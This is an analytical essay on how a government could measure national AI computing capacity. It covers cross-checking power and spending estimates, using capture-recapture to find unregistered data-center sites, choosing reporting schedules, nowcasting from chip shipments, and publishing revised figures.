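Analysts can estimate OpenAI's computing power from two separate records. The company disclosed that the data centers it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that power among the Nvidia models on sale while OpenAI was adding capacity, and arrives at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A second calculation divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and arrives at 1.64 million. The results differ by 6 percent, although either could be off by 25 percent or more.

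Both calculations depend on matching units and dates. If the 1.9 GW covered whole buildings and not just computing equipment, the first estimate would fall to little more than 1 million. The second estimate requires converting a year's spending into the rate at year-end. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024. At $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent, that would rent 146,000 H100-equivalents all year. But spending was rising, and Epoch AI estimates that it had reached an annual rate of $3.58 billion by December, enough for 209,000.

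The methods do not always agree this closely. For OpenAI at the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending that year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. A return in which operators list their chips by model and number would settle the question.

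Worldwide chip sales can be compared with observed sites. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, companies had bought about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. If installation takes three months, about 39 million were running in early December. Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT capacity. The five largest average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that ratio all 99 would hold about 17 million. Dividing by the list's estimated coverage of 46 percent gives a world total of 37 million.

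The agreement between 37 and 39 million is weak evidence, because the 46 percent depends on Epoch AI's sales estimates. The observed sites alone support only a minimum of about 17 million. The two datasets also overlap because Epoch AI's figures for SpaceX's chips come from studying SpaceX's sites. Epoch AI leaves such figures out when it uses chip ownership to estimate what a site contains. A government should likewise record where each figure comes from, so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice.

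Electricity records seem inconsistent with the chip estimates. Berkeley Lab puts data centers' share of US electricity consumption at 4.5 percent, an average load of about 21 GW. If 72 percent of the 39 million H100-equivalents are in the United States, they need about 33 GW of capacity, including cooling. Epoch AI puts average use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so AI alone would draw 20 to 27 GW. That would leave little or nothing for other data center work such as email, banking and video.

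Most of the conflict disappears when the dates match. If the lab's figure is for 2025, the matching chip count is the number running in mid-2025, about 9 million H100-equivalents worldwide and 6.5 million in the United States. At 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a reasonable ratio for that older mix of chips, the same steps give 6 to 8.5 GW, or 30 to 40 percent of the lab's total.

Some differences remain even then. In one analysis, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of chips by 2.5 to get the power of the whole facility, but in its sales database it uses a ratio of roughly two. Chips rated at 10 GW would need 25 GW by the first ratio and about 20 GW by the second. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares two global electricity series that differ for a similar reason. S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily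 operators use it, while the International Energy Agency tries to estimate consumption more directly.

Sales data usually overstate installed capacity because they include chips not yet installed, while lists of observed sites usually understate it because they miss some sites. A census total should normally fall between the two. If it is higher than cumulative sales, the agency should look for double counting or smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China. If the total is lower than the capacity visible in overhead imagery, the census is missing large operators.

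### Estimating the sites on neither list

An agency can also estimate how many sites it has missed by comparing its register with a list that somebody else compiled. Suppose the register has 1,100 sites. Researchers working separately from satellite images and permits find 400 sites, and 320 of those are on the register. If the 400 are typical, the register includes 80 percent of all sites, so its 1,100 are 80 percent of the total:

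estimated total = sites on one list × sites on the other / sites on both = 1,100 × 400 / 320 = 1,375

The two lists together name 1,180 different sites, and an estimated 195 more are on neither. This estimate uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

With lists of this size, chance would make the estimate vary by about 60 sites either way. Matching mistakes can cause larger errors. If clerks missed 20 of the 320 matches because the register used a subsidiary's name, the estimate would rise to 1,467, adding 92 sites that do not exist. The agency also has to leave the register unchanged until the comparison is finished. If it first added the 80 sites it had missed, all 400 would match, and the formula would give 1,180, as if no site were missing from both lists.

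The most serious problem is that a site's size affects its chance of being on each list. A 500 MW campus is easy to see from above and hard for a regulator to overlook, so it will probably be on both lists, while a 2 MW room in an office building may be on neither. The table divides the same sites into two groups and applies the formula to each.

| Sites | On the register | Found by researchers | On both | Estimate |
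|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 190 | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Small | 910 | 200 | 130 | 1,400 |
| Sum of the groups | 1,100 | 400 | 320 | 1,600 |

The single estimate of 1,375 sites was 14 percent too low because large sites made up half of the 400 that researchers found but only one in eight of all sites. This made the register look 80 percent complete when it had only 69 percent of the sites. Estimating large and small sites separately corrects the error as long as sites within each group are about equally easy to find. The agency could divide the small sites further, by region or type of operator, but with only 130 matches the estimates would soon become erratic.

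Existing lists favor large sites. The collection in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity but includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

A register can cover a much larger share of capacity than of sites. If each large site in the example has 50,000 H100-equivalents and each small one has 1,000, the register covers 91 percent of the country's capacity. The ten missing large sites hold slightly more capacity than the 490 missing small ones. The agency should therefore try to identify every large site by name and use the formula mainly for small ones.

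For its census of farms, USDA NASS, the statistics service of the US Department of Agriculture, mails forms to the farms it knows about and separately surveys sample areas of land to find farms missing from its mailing list. In the 2022 census, the missing farms tended to be small. Some had started after NASS made its list, and NASS had wrongly classified others as not being farms. A compute census would probably also miss buildings that opened after the agency made its list.

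The Census Bureau checks its population count in a similar way, by surveying a sample of neighborhoods again and matching people to the original forms. For 2020, it found that the national total was almost exactly right but that the census had undercounted Hispanic residents by a net 5 percent and overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by about 1.6 percent.

Matching two lists can't reveal people who avoid both. The Bureau corrects part of this error for Black men by checking its counts of men and women against birth and death records. Sales data can provide a similar outside check for chips. If a country's buyers have received 12 million H100-equivalents but the census has found only 8 million after correcting for missing sites, installation delays are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

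### How quickly a count goes out of date

Even a complete count soon goes out of date. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a count that is t years old includes 1/3.3ᵗ of the present total. Growth was slower in the year to November 2026, at a factor of 2.6, so the table covers both rates.

| Age of the figure | Share of the present total at 3.3 times a year | At 2.6 times a year |
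|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 79% |
| 12 months | 30% | 38% |
| 18 months | 17% | 24% |

Epoch AI finds signs that growth in quarterly additions has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. At either rate, a year-old figure would be well under half of the current total. An old figure is less of a problem when comparing two countries, if both figures are for the same date.

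An agency therefore has to weigh completeness against speed. Suppose it can publish at once with 90 percent of capacity covered, or spend three more months chasing missing returns and reach 98 percent. At the slower growth rate, the later figure would cover 77 percent of the capacity that existed when it was published. The agency should publish the first figure and revise it.

### Annual, quarterly or at every change

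The table compares four reporting schedules for the 127 sites with at least 1,000 chips in the hypothetical country with a million H100s. A full return takes six hours. Under the last schedule, every site files one full return, and each large site also reports 12 changes a year and each smaller one two. Each change takes an hour to report. Capacity grows 2.6-fold each year. The share is highest when a figure comes out and lowest just before the next one.

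| Schedule | Age of the latest figure | Share of the present total | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, published after six months | 6 to 18 months | 62% to 24% | 760 |
| Quarterly, published after six weeks | 1.5 to 4.5 months | 89% to 70% | 3,050 |
| Quarterly for 27 large sites, annual for the rest | 1.5 to 4.5 months, with small sites estimated | 89% to 70% | 1,250 |
| Each change within 30 days, published monthly | 1 to 2 months | 92% to 85% | 1,290 |

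Errors last longer when companies report every change than when they file a full count each quarter. If a company sells 5,000 chips and forgets to report it, those chips stay on the register until somebody notices. The agency can't tell whether an operator that files nothing has had no changes or has stopped reporting. The annual return is meant to catch such mistakes, but by then a year of monthly totals may be wrong. A quarterly count starts fresh each time, so an omission in one quarter does not automatically carry over to the next.

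Large companies would file most of the reports under any schedule. Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Surveying them too often could make them less likely to respond. Young, Rodhouse and colleagues write that the National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) asks some large farm producers to answer more than 20 surveys a year, which has contributed to nonresponse.

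The third schedule is probably the best compromise. The agency could also require large sites to report within 30 days when they open a building or transfer more than 10,000 chips. These changes are large enough to affect the national total, and because they are rare, reporting them would add little work.

However often the census runs, every return should describe the same moment, such as midnight at the end of the quarter. If operators reported whatever they had on the day they filled in the form, one that answered three months late would typically report 27 percent more capacity than if it had answered on time. Chips transferred between companies in the meantime could appear on both companies' returns or on neither.

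### Estimating the present from shipments

Between counts, the agency can estimate the current total from recent partial data, a method economists call nowcasting. This is easier for chips than for many other subjects because chips are shipped before they are used. Suppose a census finds 10 million H100-equivalents working on September 30, suppliers report their shipments to the country each month, and installation takes three months.

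1. Chips shipped in July, August and September start work in October, November and December. The monthly shipments were 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 million H100-equivalents, or 2.7 million in total.
2. Operators retire about 0.1 million over the same three months.
3. The estimate for December 31 is 10 + 2.7 − 0.1 = 12.6 million.

The agency could make this estimate in October, almost three months before the date it describes, but the result depends heavily on the installation time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install its hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. If every operator cut its delay to one month during the autumn, another 2.3 million H100-equivalents shipped in October and November would be running by December 31, raising the total by 18 percent to 14.9 million. The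 agency should ask for delivery and start dates in each quarterly return and use them to update the delay it assumes.

The census also needs shipment counts for each chip model. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying the number of chips by the previous quarter's average computing power per chip would have given 1.65 million, about 18 percent too low.

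Revenue is a poorer substitute for shipments. Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any cloud company receives them. Converting its financial quarters to calendar quarters adds a small error. Epoch AI assumes that sales are spread evenly over each financial quarter, which puts slightly too many chips in the earlier calendar quarter when sales are rising. At the current growth rate, the error is about 3 percent of a quarter's chips.

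### Revising figures that are already public

Some returns will arrive late, and the agency will keep finding sites that were already running. It should add this capacity to the quarter in which it existed and keep every earlier version of the figure. The table continues the example, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Total for | Published in August | Published in November | Published in February |
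|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| September 30 | 9.9 (nowcast) | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| December 31 | | 12.6 (nowcast) | 13.1 |

Comparing the first counts for September and December gives growth of 31 percent in a quarter, or a factor of 2.9 a year. Using the revised September figure gives 27 percent, or a factor of 2.6 a year. The table also shows how accurate the agency's nowcasts are. The one for December was 4 percent too low.

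Farm statisticians had the same problem when their mailing lists changed. USDA NASS's *General Questions* explains that totals from the list alone may not be comparable between censuses, because the list's coverage varies. For the 2002 census, NASS recalculated its 1997 figures with the new method so that users could compare the two censuses.

A total without a stated reference date can mislead in a similar way. Two versions of Epoch AI's site list from late 2026 put SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,246 MW. From those figures alone, a reader can't tell whether SpaceX switched on another 300 MW or Epoch AI corrected its estimate. A government release should report growth and corrections separately.

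### What each release should contain

The sample below is the November release for the same invented country. Operators reported 8.9 million H100-equivalents. The agency estimated another 0.7 million for listed sites that did not answer and 0.4 million for sites missing from the register.

| Item | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Reference date | September 30 |
| Total working capacity | 10.0 million H100-equivalents, at peak 8-bit speed without sparsity |
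| Range | 9.5 to 11.0 million |
| Response rate | 88% of listed sites, 93% of listed capacity |
| Imputed share of the total | 11%, of which 7 points are for silent sites and 4 for missing ones |
| Revision history | June 30 total raised from 7.8 to 8.1 million: 0.2 million from late returns and 0.1 million from newly found sites |
| Nowcast | 12.6 million for December 31 |

The range comes from the two estimated parts. The silent sites could hold between 0.4 and 1.2 million chips and the missing ones between 0.2 and 0.9 million, so the total could be as low as 9.5 million or as high as 11 million. The range extends further upward than downward because a single undiscovered campus could add several hundred thousand chips. It also assumes the returns are accurate. If inspections found that operators understated their chips by 2 percent on average, the agency should add about 0.2 million to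 the total and explain the change.

The release gives the response rate by capacity as well as by site because one large company's refusal could widen the range a lot but barely change the rate by site.

Revisions need the same confidentiality check as totals. If the only late return in June came from one company, publishing a correction of 0.2 million would reveal that company's capacity. The agency could publish one figure of 0.3 million that combines the late return with newly found sites, or delay the correction until other companies' changes could conceal it.
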